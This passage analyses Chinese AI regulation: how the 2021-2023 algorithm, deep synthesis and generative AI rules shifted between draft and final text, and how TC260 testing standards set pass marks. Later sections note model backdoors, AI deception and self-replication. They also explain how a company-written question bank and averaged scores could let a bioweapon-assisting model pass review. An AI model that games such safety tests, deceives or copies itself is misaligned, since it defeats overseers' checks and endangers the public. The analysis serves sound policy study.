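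| User tags | No discriminatory or biased tags (Art. 10) | Ban removed (Art. 10) | Companies |
| Ranking rules | Companies must make them more transparent (Art. 12) | Government "encourages" companies to do so (Art. 12) | Companies |
| News | No separate article | News services need a permit and may not generate fake news (Art. 13) | CAC |
| Competition | Part of an article on manipulation (Art. 13) | Separate article that adds monopolies and obstruction of rivals (Art. 15) | SAMR |
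| Older users | No clause | Services must suit them and help to detect fraud (Art. 19) | Older users, MPS |
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan (Art. 27) | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 31) | All four agencies |

Sheehan believes that SAMR probably asked for the competition article in return for its signature, and DigiChina also connects the article to SAMR. The draft already banned "improper competition" and "self-preferencing", in which a platform favours its own products, but the final text dropped "self-preferencing". The draft would also have let the CAC fine companies for improper competition, whereas the final text leaves such cases to the responsible agency under existing law, which for monopolies is SAMR. This change protected SAMR's jurisdiction and is good evidence of bargaining.

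The ethics reviews fit the theory less well, since the science ministry led work on AI ethics at the time but did not sign the rules. It may have had another way to influence the text. Nine agencies issued guidance on algorithms between the draft and the final version, and DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) shows that the recipients included local science offices.

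The changes to user tags and ranking rules made compliance cheaper, as the theory predicts when an economic ministry joins, but the maximum fine more than tripled, so the rule did not become softer overall. The official order adds only that the CAC approved the text on 16 November and the other three agencies agreed to it.

### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

Deepfakes are realistic fake images or sounds made with AI. They became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator responded in November with a rule on online audio and video. In the CAC's published answers about the rule, an official warned that "deepfakes" (深度伪造)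 could create political and national security risks.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large film and games businesses, had reason to fear that a rule on deepfakes would hold back other uses of generated media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that said it was unscientific to call all such media "deepfakes" and proposed the term "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The report acknowledged dangers such as fraud but advised governments not to rush into regulation. According to Sheehan, state media had never used the new term before.

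The Central Committee used the term "deepfakes" in December 2020, but by January 2022 the CAC was using "deep synthesis" in the title and text of its draft. The Chinese explanatory note in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) uses "deepfakes" only when citing the party's instruction.

Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for the term or the drafters adopted it on their own. The CAC had already used neutral descriptions in its legal texts. Its 2019 audio and video rule refers to false images and sound made with deep learning, and its 2021 algorithm draft refers to "generative or synthetic" algorithms. Tencent therefore influenced the name, but its effect on the substance is uncertain.

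The broader term may have worked against Tencent. Regulators had been concerned mainly with face-swapping, but the draft also covered image enhancement, text generation and question-and-answer dialogues. The final rule therefore covered chatbots, and the agencies signed it five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Changes to the deep synthesis rule

The other three agencies signed the final rule without SAMR. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has an English version titled *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), but the article on filing is garbled, so the table follows the official Chinese text for that article.

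| Subject | Draft, January 2022 | Final text, November 2022 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Names only the CAC (Art. 3) | Adds the telecoms and police authorities (Art. 3) | MIIT, MPS |
| Company systems | Include protection of minors and staff training (Art. 7) | Drops both; adds ethics reviews and measures against fraud (Art. 7) | MPS, on fraud |
| Identity checks | Providers must verify users (Art. 9) | Lists methods, such as phone and identity card numbers (Art. 9) | MPS |
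| Prominent labels | Compulsory for all listed services, including chatbots and imitated voices (Art. 14) | Compulsory only if the content might confuse or mislead the public (Art. 17) | Companies |
| Filing | All providers, including firms that supply the technology (Arts. 2, 19) | Providers that can influence public opinion, and their technical suppliers (Art. 19) | Companies with little public influence |
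| Suspension | A penalty for breaking the rule (Art. 22) | Also possible when regulators find a major information security risk (Art. 21) | All three agencies |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 22) | Penalties follow other laws (Art. 22) | Unclear |

The labelling change made the rule cheaper for companies to follow, and the MIIT had an interest in that. The filing change may only have removed an inconsistency, because the draft required all providers to file under the recommendation rule, which required filings only from services that could influence opinion.

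The police gained from the new duty to prevent fraud, but the CAC had its own reasons to include it. In its note on the draft, the CAC had already mentioned criminals who impersonate others, and it again expressed concern about online scams when the final rule appeared, as Jiang reported in *China's internet censors target technology behind deepfakes*.

Article 24, which was not in the draft, is a stronger sign of bargaining. It requires companies in online publishing, culture and video to also obey the regulators for those fields. The culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator had signed the 2019 rule but did not sign this one. The article protects their powers, and companies had little reason to ask for a second set of obligations.

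### What companies file

A provider covered by the recommendation rule must file its algorithm within ten working days of starting a service. It submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to publish. In principle this is a record, not a licence, and the CAC must accept a complete filing within 30 working days.

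China already had similar registers for books, construction projects and websites. The body that later became the MIIT ran the early internet registers, so control of the algorithm register extended the CAC's role. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had proposed an algorithm register in 2016, after the death of a student who had received a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, another expert pointed the CAC to New York City's public list of the algorithms that city agencies use, although the Chinese register covers companies.

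In August 2022, the CAC published the first 30 filings, which contained little detail. The entry for the trending list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a formula that adds together scores for searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate". Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the registry's user manual and found that companies privately submit much more. They must list the datasets used for training, with sources, and state whether the algorithm processes biometric or other personal data. They also upload a security self-assessment. The manual does not require them to submit the underlying code.

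The content of the self-assessment is not public. Sheehan thinks that the CAC probably modelled it on a 2018 rule for online services, which DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates. Under that rule, a company evaluates itself or hires an outside body, corrects any weaknesses and sends a report to the local CAC office and the police. It must do so before it launches a covered service or makes a major technical change to one. The evaluation covers:

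- staff who manage security and check content
- checks on users' real identities
- records of users' activity and posts
- protection of personal data and measures against illegal content
- complaint procedures
- technical help for the CAC, the police and the state security agencies

### Why public opinion became the trigger

The filing duty and the security assessment apply to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity". The 2018 rule defines these as forums, short videos, livestreams, chat groups and similar services, and any other service that lets people express opinions publicly or could incite them to act. The CAC had applied a similar test to new technology in online news in a 2017 rule, translated by DigiChina. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, attributes the 2018 rule to a fear of sudden shocks from new technologies.

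The CAC probably reused the test because it suited the agency's job and legal powers. The 2018 rule already had a legal basis in the Cybersecurity Law. By reusing that rule's trigger, the agency could extend an existing procedure to algorithms without justifying a new kind of risk. The documents do not show whether it considered another test.

The filing trigger limits what the registry can do about frontier risk. The first filings included apps that recommend parenting tips, because such apps can influence the public. Neither rule covers a model that serves no users online, so a company would not have had to file a model that could help design a biological weapon if it used the model only in its own laboratory. The "risk of losing control" in the 2018 assessment refers to losing control of social mobilisation rather than of AI.

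Article 15 of the deep synthesis rule comes closer to a test of capability. It requires a security assessment for tools that can generate or edit faces and voices, regardless of audience size, and for tools that produce objects or scenes that might affect national security. The article is still aimed at impersonation and harmful images. Neither rule mentions weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The drafts, written before the other agencies signed, did not mention them either.

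Regulators also had limited ability to check what companies told them. At one meeting, ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites. In a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, an IT professional pointed out that a single illegal post reveals a failure of content checks, whereas the effects of a recommendation algorithm appear only in statistics collected over a long period. The writer therefore doubted that regulators could tell whether a company had really audited its algorithm.

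## The 2023 rule on generative AI

China's third binding AI rule covers generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. In July, it and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. This rule changed more between draft and final version than either of the two earlier ones. The final version loosens most of the burdensome duties, promotes the industry and excludes research and internal use.

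### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau seems to have written the draft, whereas the agency's legal bureau probably wrote the two earlier rules. Sheehan inferred this from which bureau collected public comments on each draft. The CAC appears to have shown the earlier drafts to other ministries before publishing them for comment, and to have consulted those ministries again after the comments came in. If it did the same in 2023, the economic ministries saw the strict draft before April and either failed to soften it or did not try.

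The draft was probably prepared over a long period rather than rushed out in response to ChatGPT. Kawashima's (川島, 2025) study of how the rule balances regulation and innovation, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, found signs of this. The draft's articles on training data and human labelling reflected a good knowledge of how developers build models.

Public comments closed on 10 May. The CAC approved the measures on 23 May, according to the order in the State Council's gazette, and the seven agency heads signed on 10 July. The other agencies could have asked for changes in the seven weeks between, but the order records only that they agreed.

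The signatories were the CAC, the NDRC, the education ministry, the MOST, the MIIT, the MPS and the broadcasting regulator. The market regulator, which had signed the recommendation rule, did not sign this one.

### What changed

The table draws on English translations of both texts. The draft is from Huang, Toner and colleagues' *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and the final text is from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Cai Peng, of the law firm Zhong Lun, published the Chinese versions side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023). The last column is again an inference from each agency's job.

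| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products to serve the public (Art. 2) | Services to the mainland public; excludes research and internal use (Art. 2) | Developers, research bodies |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to improve accuracy (Art. 4) | Companies |
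| Quality of training data | Providers must "ensure" truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers take measures to "increase" them (Art. 7) | Companies |
| Sources of training data | Providers answer for their legality (Art. 7) | Data and foundation models must have lawful sources (Art. 7) | Unclear |
| Real-name checks | Required (Art. 9) | Clause removed, but the Cybersecurity Law still applies | Little change |
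| User profiling | Banned if based on users' inputs and usage (Art. 11) | Ban removed; no collection of unnecessary personal data (Art. 11) | Companies |
| Overreliance and addiction | Providers protect all users (Art. 10) | Providers protect minors (Art. 10) | Companies |
| Prohibited output | Retraining or similar steps to prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop it, correct the model and report to regulators; no deadline (Art. 14) | Companies; regulators gain reports |
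| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) | Companies |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and suspension (Art. 21) | Companies |
| Promotion of the industry | One short article (Art. 3) | Three articles (Arts. 3, 5, 6) | NDRC, MIIT, MOST, companies |
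| Supervision | CAC and unnamed departments | Eight policy fields named (Art. 16) | The other signatories |
| Foreign services | No separate article | CAC can have them blocked (Art. 20) | CAC |

### Accuracy and training data

The accuracy duties were the hardest part of the draft to meet. Language models generate likely sequences of words and sometimes produce false statements, which developers call hallucinations. Kawashima points out that a strict reading of the draft would have allowed none. The final text tolerates some and ties the duty to the type of service, so regulators could presumably expect more accuracy from a medical advice app than from a storytelling app.

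The duty on training data changed in the same way. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a move from judging results to judging conduct. A provider could have broken the draft rule because its data contained errors, whereas the final text requires a regulator to ask whether the provider took effective measures to improve the data. Sun and Zeng considered the original standard practically impossible to meet because developers collect much of their data from the internet.

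The final text still requires providers to use lawful data, and adds that any foundation model they build on must also have a lawful source. This affects companies that adapt another developer's model instead of training their own. The text also keeps the duties to write clear instructions for human labellers, train them and check samples of their work, and adds an assessment of labelling quality.

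The controls on political speech stayed strict. The final text still requires adherence to "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism. It adds a ban on content that harms the nation's image, and the requirements now apply to users as well as providers. The main concession was to drop the draft's ban on anything that might upset the economic or social order and refer instead to content that laws and regulations already prohibit. Kawashima thinks this makes the ban more predictable.

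### Users, corrections and penalties

Removing the real-name clause probably changed little, though it looks like a large concession. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators, which include most chatbot providers, to check users' identities. That duty still serves the MPS, which has an interest in identifying users.

The change on profiling had more effect. The draft barred providers from building profiles of users from what they typed and how they used the service. The final text contains no such ban, which Sun and Zeng read as greater freedom to profile. The draft also banned providers from giving users' inputs to others, while the final text bans this only when it is illegal. In return, users gained explicit rights to see and copy their personal information, in addition to the draft's rights to request corrections and deletions. The clauses on profiling and sharing had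 protected the public from companies. They did not serve to protect the party, and no agency that signed the rule had privacy as its main job.

Article 14 of the final text still requires providers to correct the model through measures such as retraining, so Sun and Zeng understate the duty when they write that providers need only stop and remove illegal content. The CAC dropped the three-month deadline. It would have been difficult to enforce because developers cannot guarantee that retraining will remove a behaviour completely. Providers must now report illegal content and illegal use to regulators, which the draft did not require.

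The change in penalties was smaller than it appears. Authorities can still impose fines under the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws that Article 21 cites. The change removed only the fallback fine for breaches that those laws do not cover, and its maximum of 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) would hardly have deterred a large technology company. The CAC had already dropped its own scale of fines from the deep synthesis rule in November 2022, so the NDRC's arrival is not needed to explain the change.

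The same is true of the security assessment. The CAC had similarly narrowed the filing duty in the deep synthesis rule. Regulators then made the narrower duty stricter in practice. Sheehan found that they did not accept filings until they were satisfied with a model, which made the registry close to a licensing system. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings and received approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect.

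The sources disagree about how much the final text requires of companies during inspections. The draft required providers to supply descriptions of their training data, labelling rules and basic algorithms on request. Article 19 of the final text requires them to explain similar matters and give "necessary" technical and data support. Kawashima regards this as a lighter requirement, while Sun and Zeng think it obliges companies to hand over the data and algorithms themselves. The article does not explicitly require that, but an inspector could cite the word "necessary" to ask for them. The final text also requires inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, which the draft did not.

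### How the CAC came to share supervision

Five articles of the draft assigned tasks to the CAC by name, sometimes alongside unnamed departments. The CAC would receive security assessments, set further requirements for training data, demand information from providers, take complaints from users and impose penalties. In the final text, all five passages refer only to the "relevant" departments or to state provisions.

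The new Article 16 lists the authorities for the internet, development and reform, education, science, industry, public security, broadcasting, and press and publication. They supervise generative AI "based on their respective duties". The press regulator did not sign the rule, although the article names its field. Article 2 gives priority to any separate state rules on news, publishing, film, television and the arts, which protects the agencies that regulate those fields.

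These changes are the best evidence of bargaining in the 2023 text. They give the agencies that signed the rule a recognised role, and companies had little reason to ask for eight supervisors instead of one. But the earlier rules changed in a similar way, and the recommendation rule did not become softer overall when other agencies joined. Shared supervision shows that the CAC needed the other agencies' agreement, but not which of them asked for lighter duties.

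The new promotion clauses also match the signatories' work. Article 6 supports shared computing power, public training data and the opening of government data, which fall within the work of the NDRC and its data bureau. It also mentions chips, which concern the MIIT. The measures now also cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which falls in MOST's field, as a legal basis. None of these clauses gives a named agency a budget or a power, but they allow the economic ministries to cite a CAC rule in support of their own programmes.

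Article 20 also gave the CAC the power to ask other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. Chinese users had been buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao, and the authorities had already told Tencent and Ant Group to stop offering access to the chatbot, according to a Nikkei report that Kawashima cites. The CAC therefore made concessions on accuracy and data but extended its control over which models the public could access.

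### Pressure on the CAC between April and July

Criticism of the accuracy duties began within weeks. At a late-April conference at Renmin University in Beijing, Baidu vice-president Wu Mengyi argued that demanding accurate output conflicted with the way generative AI works, and that early regulation should focus on illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, similarly objected to a uniform demand for truthful data and output. Kawashima cites a published conference summary for both statements.

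Baidu had a direct interest in the outcome because it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group of users in March. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Chinese scholars proposed specific changes at roundtables and in articles, and that large companies, "particularly Baidu", quietly lobbied for similar ones. It cites a Wall Street Journal article of 16 March 2023 about Ernie Bot's launch as its source for the lobbying, but that article appeared almost four weeks before the draft, so it cannot document lobbying to change it. The public statement at Renmin University is better evidence of what Baidu wanted, though it does not show what the company told officials in private.

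Other companies, including Xiaomi, SenseTime and Megvii, also gave their views, as did research institutes connected to the MIIT. Sun and Zeng write that several changes "appear attributable" to this feedback. In their earlier article, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), they used public statements to work out what companies and lawyers had probably submitted to the CAC, so their account of how these comments influenced the rule is also an inference.

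On 28 April, the Politburo, the party's senior decision-making body, held a meeting chaired by Xi that called for attention to the development of general AI, an environment that encourages innovation, and attention to preventing risks. When the final rule appeared, the authorities gave this instruction as their first reason for it in the official answers to journalists' questions (答记者问). It is the only influence on the text that they acknowledge.

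Economic conditions favoured a lighter rule. Growth had been weak in 2022, and that October the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models. Chinese leaders could not yet know that stockpiles and redesigned chips would reduce the effect of the restrictions. The record youth unemployment rate for June 2023, often cited in accounts of this period, came too late to influence the text that the CAC approved in May.

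Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI governance, summed up the case for the final rule in the magazine Caijing on 14 July, the day after the rule was published. The Carnegie Endowment translates her title as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase often used in Party circles. The word translated as "security", *anquan*, can also mean safety. On this argument, technological weakness is itself a danger, so a rule that holds back development can leave the country less secure even if it prevents some harm. Zhang was explaining a decision the agencies had already made, so her article shows how supporters justified the rule rather than what caused the changes.

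### How well each explanation fits

Criticism from experts and companies best explains the change to the accuracy duties. The critics objected to those duties publicly before the CAC approved the text, and the final wording meets their objection. The companies' influence is much harder to separate from the MIIT's. CAICT belongs to the MIIT, so Cheng may have been expressing a technical opinion, her ministry's position, or both. The companies' and the ministry's interests coincided here, so the change would look the same whichever had more influence.

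The Politburo's instruction explains the promotion clauses and the general direction of the changes. It was too broad to settle whether providers could profile users or how quickly they had to retrain a model. Judging by the timing, Kawashima thinks the leadership probably framed the instruction with the draft's revision in mind, and notes that it mentioned development and innovation before risk.

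He also infers strong resistance from other agencies, citing the joint signature and Article 16. He reads the text as a temporary balance between officials who prioritize control and those who prioritize innovation. He found a similar change in competition policy. China pursued its large internet platforms aggressively in 2021, then brought far fewer prominent cases in 2022 as the economy suffered.

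That comparison suggests that a general turn towards growth began before the NDRC signed any AI rule. It also makes the April draft harder to explain, because the CAC should have written a lenient draft from the start if the leadership's priorities alone had determined the text. The strict draft suggests that the CAC kept following its own priorities after the wider policy had changed, then gave way to outside pressure. This fits the bargaining theory, although the pressure could have come from the leadership as well as from other ministries.

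The NDRC's contribution is uncertain. Its signature and the clauses on computing and data show that it took part, but no published comment or interview links it to the removal of a particular duty. The Carnegie Endowment presents the NDRC's rise as part of a wider decision to put economic recovery ahead of control, which may be correct but does not show what the NDRC asked for. No account names a critic of the profiling ban or an agency that asked for its removal, and companies were the obvious beneficiaries.

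The CAC may also have found some concessions easy to make. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one person, while a post can spread to millions. If so, the CAC could accept some chatbot errors without compromising on its main concern. This explanation is based on reasoning about the technology rather than on an official statement.

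Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, doubt that the final text was lenient and treat it as a political choice to slow generative AI. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* takes a middle position, that control remained the main purpose but the revisions left room for development. The two readings differ partly because they use different baselines. The final rule was much lighter than the draft, but companies still faced more obligations before launching a chatbot than they had before ChatGPT.

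### Frontier risk in the two texts

Neither version directly addresses frontier risk. They do not mention biological or chemical weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, or loss of control, and they do not require developers to test a model's capabilities. The official answers to journalists list false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as the problems the rule was meant to address. Zou's *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* likewise describes the measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services, especially risks concerning information content.

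The draft included computer code in its definition of generative AI and required providers to suspend or cut off users who wrote malicious software. That requirement was the draft's only explicit reference to a cyber threat, and the final text mentions neither code nor malicious software. The omission probably has little legal effect, because the final text still covers "other content", which can include code, and requires providers to act against "illegal activities", which should include most uses of malware.

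A few general clauses could apply indirectly to dangerous uses. If a user asked a public chatbot for help with a weapon, the provider would have to act against the illegal activity, keep a record and report it. These duties begin only when the provider discovers the misuse, so they do not require it to check before launch whether the model could give such help. Article 13, which requires "safe, stable, and sustained" services, appears to concern reliable access, since its stated purpose is to ensure users' normal use.

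### A powerful model tested only inside a company

The exclusion in Article 2 covers companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the public in mainland China. Lawyers at Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the exclusion greatly reduced the burden on developers and reassured businesses that wanted to use AI for their own work. They attributed the change to public comments.

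Suppose a Chinese company trains a frontier model that can find unknown flaws in software and give expert help with dangerous pathogens. The table shows when the measures would apply to the model.

| What the company does | Do the measures apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests the model in its own laboratory | No | It has not offered a service to the public |
| Lets its staff use the model for their work | No | Article 2 excludes internal use |
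| Supplies it to another Chinese company for internal use | Probably not | An expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account supports such supply, according to Sun and Zeng |
| Offers it only to users abroad | No | Article 2 covers the mainland public |
| Opens a chatbot to the mainland public | Yes | The duties apply, with an assessment and filing if the service can influence public opinion |

While a model stays inside the company, the measures do not require a security assessment or a report of dangerous behaviour, and regulators cannot use Article 19 to inspect it. Yet some of the worst outcomes could happen before the public launch that triggers the rule. A hacker could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions on the company's network during a test.

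Despite the exclusion, the cybersecurity and data laws still apply to the company's networks and data. Kawashima notes that the 2021 ethical norms also cover researchers who do not serve the public, but these norms are not binding. A company that plans a public launch must also consider the measures while training the model, because Articles 7 and 8 regulate how providers obtain and label training data. Those articles would not require it to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

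The draft may also have already contained much of this exclusion. The English translation by Huang and colleagues lists research and development separately from services to the public, which suggests that the draft covered both. But the Chinese sentence can also mean that the draft covered research and development only when they led to a public service. Lawyers writing on the blog Inside Privacy interpreted it in this narrower way (*China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*, 2023). If they were right, the final text mainly made an existing limit explicit.

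Even on the broader reading, the draft would not have required a safety test for the model in the example. It required a security assessment before a company offered a product to the public, under the 2018 procedure that the CAC had designed for online opinion and mobilisation. The duties it imposed during development concerned discrimination, the quality and legality of data, and labelling.

The broader reading, however, would have given the CAC some authority over model development. Draft Article 7 let the agency add its own requirements for training data, and a later rule could have built on that authority. The final text removed this option for models that are never released to the public. Kawashima points out that the European Union's AI Act also excludes development before a product reaches the market, so China's exclusion need not reflect a particular indifference to frontier risk.

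### Whether the softening made AI less safe

The softening probably did little harm to safety. The Carnegie Endowment calls the draft's accuracy standard "effectively impossible", and a duty that no developer can meet lets regulators choose whom to punish without helping anyone make a model safer. Much of the draft also concerned speech, and Sheehan identified information control as a central goal of both the draft and the two earlier rules. A model could have met every content rule in the draft and still been able to help with a cyberattack. Wu's proposal to concentrate on illegal use would, if anything, have focused regulators more on serious misuse.

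This argument is strongest for the accuracy duties and weaker for some of the others. The ban on profiling users protected them from manipulation, and companies could have obeyed it. The duty to prevent overreliance, which first covered all users and now covers only minors, addressed a psychological harm that regulators later took up again. The three-month deadline targeted forbidden content, but it would have pushed developers to get better at removing unwanted behaviour from models, which also matters for dangerous capabilities. The new reporting duty offsets part of that loss by helping regulators learn about misuse.

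For frontier risk, the 2023 rule was mainly a missed opportunity. The agencies argued over whether AI output had to be true and who would supervise it, and no signatory appears to have proposed a test for catastrophic capabilities. This fits the prediction that a risk stays out of binding text unless an agency pushes to include it. The evidence is limited because the agencies' comments are private, and an agency could have raised the subject without success.

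The change also moved the detailed work to TC260, which announced plans for 48 national standards between May and July 2023, three of them on generative AI. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), the resulting standards reflect concern about content the party finds objectionable.

### Legal position in 2026

The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Despite the word "interim" in their title, they have no expiry date, and the national AI law that might replace them was still in preparation in late 2026. They therefore appear to remain in force as a departmental rule that still excludes research and internal use.

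Article 16 requires the responsible departments to write rules or guidelines that regulate generative AI by type and grade. In principle, these could put the most capable models in their own grade and set stricter conditions for offering them to the public. To cover a model that stays inside a company, the agencies would have to amend Article 2 or issue a separate rule. Any new duty would still need a basis in a law or a State Council decision.

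## The technical standards for testing generative AI, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 rule on generative AI requires a security assessment but does not set a passing score. TC260 set the passing scores in its Basic Safety Requirements for Generative AI Services. The four versions published between October 2023 and April 2025 use nearly the same list of 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden, discriminatory or unlawful content. Only the February 2024 version mentions AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make weapons, and companies did not have to test for any of these.

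### From a legal duty to a pass mark

SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the 2024 version as a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17 of the 2023 rule. The rule requires "effective measures" to improve training data and output. The standard sets numerical requirements for these measures, such as how many answers a company must check and what share of them must be free of listed risks.

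The first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was a draft for comment. Under it, providers were to assess themselves against every provision and submit the results when they filed their service with the regulator. The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), kept this link between assessment and filing. A provider could do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. Each provision was marked "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence attached. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers in charge of the safety and legal parts of the assessment had to sign the report.

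TC260 then turned the document into a national standard. The May 2024 draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), was open for comment until 22 July, according to Geopolitechs's *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024). The final text, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025.

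The "T" in that number marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, calls it a de facto requirement, because companies must submit their keyword lists and test questions when they register. CSET, which translated the standard, suggests that the stricter provisions may be harder to enforce because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

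### The 31 risks and the question bank

A company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. The last column of the table shows the number of risks multiplied by the minimum number of questions for each.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 | 400 |
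| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | 20 | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or critical infrastructure | 20 | 40 |

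These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870. It also writes the questions itself, which gives it considerable control over how hard the test is.

The company needs two further banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and need only cover the first two categories. The other contains questions the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot therefore cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

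### An example of a compliance test

Suppose a company wants to launch a Chinese-language text chatbot that it trained on 50 million documents. The table applies the 2025 standard's sample sizes and pass marks to invented results for this chatbot.

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 documents | At least 96% clean | 3,880 clean (97%) | Pass |
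| Training data, checked by software | 5 million documents (10%) | At least 98% clean | 4,925,000 clean (98.5%) | Pass |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 930 clean (93%) | Pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 915 clean (91.5%) | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 282 refused (94%) | Fail |
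| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 12 refused (4%) | Pass |

The chatbot fails on output safety because it needed 285 correct refusals and gave 282. The company could train it to refuse more often and test it again, but the retrained model must refuse no more than 15 of the 300 permitted questions.

An average score suits offensive or inaccurate content, where each bad answer does limited harm, but it is a poor test for catastrophic misuse. Suppose the company's 2,000 questions included 20 requests for help with a biological weapon, listed under harm to health, and the model gave useful help every time. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these requests. The model's answers to them would lower the score by about one percentage point, and the chatbot could still pass both checks on its answers. The company could also put such requests in the refusal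 bank, under terrorism, but the standard does not require it to write any questions about weapons.

### How the requirements changed

TC260's first draft was stricter than the rule it was meant to implement. In July 2023 the agencies had dropped the demand for "true and accurate" output, yet in October TC260 again required that answers contain no errors. Under the February 2024 version, providers need only reduce errors. TC260 also dropped the proposed daily limits on children's conversations with chatbots. It relaxed its accuracy requirement seven months after the CAC did, which suggests that the bodies under the CAC had not fully accepted the softer wording.

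The next table compares the technical document of 2024 with the national standard of 2025. The last column is an inference.

| Subject | February 2024 | April 2025 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on another company's model | The model must already be on file with the regulator | No such requirement | Companies that adapt other developers' models |
| Chips and software | Provider assesses whether supplies are secure and stable | Removed | Companies |
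| Users who enter prohibited content | Action after three times in a row or five in a day | Action after "many times" | Companies |
| Share of clean answers | 90%, in the chapter on assessment | 90%, in the main requirements | CAC |
| Languages | No specific rule for the question bank | Questions in every language the service supports | CAC |
| Backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) | No specific check | Regular checks and repairs | Users |
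| Models that run on a phone or other device | No separate section | Content checks, logs and security updates | CAC |

The May 2024 draft moved the risk list and all the test methods into appendices "for reference", and its main text contained no pass rate for answers. The final standard kept the appendices but restored the 90 percent pass rate to the requirements.

The draft of a related standard on data labelling would have required 30 percent of labelled data to serve security purposes, according to Concordia AI. The final version requires 3 percent, with at least 200 examples for each risk. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard, and DeepSeek joined them for the second. These developers may have asked for lighter requirements or shown the other drafters that some requirements were impractical.

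### The sentence on deception and weapons

| Version | Status | Wording on deception, self-replication, malware or weapons |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Draft technical document | None |
| February 2024 | Technical document | One sentence in chapter 4 |
| May 2024 | Draft national standard | Removed; chapter 4 becomes an overview |
| April 2025 | National standard | None; the overview has gone too |

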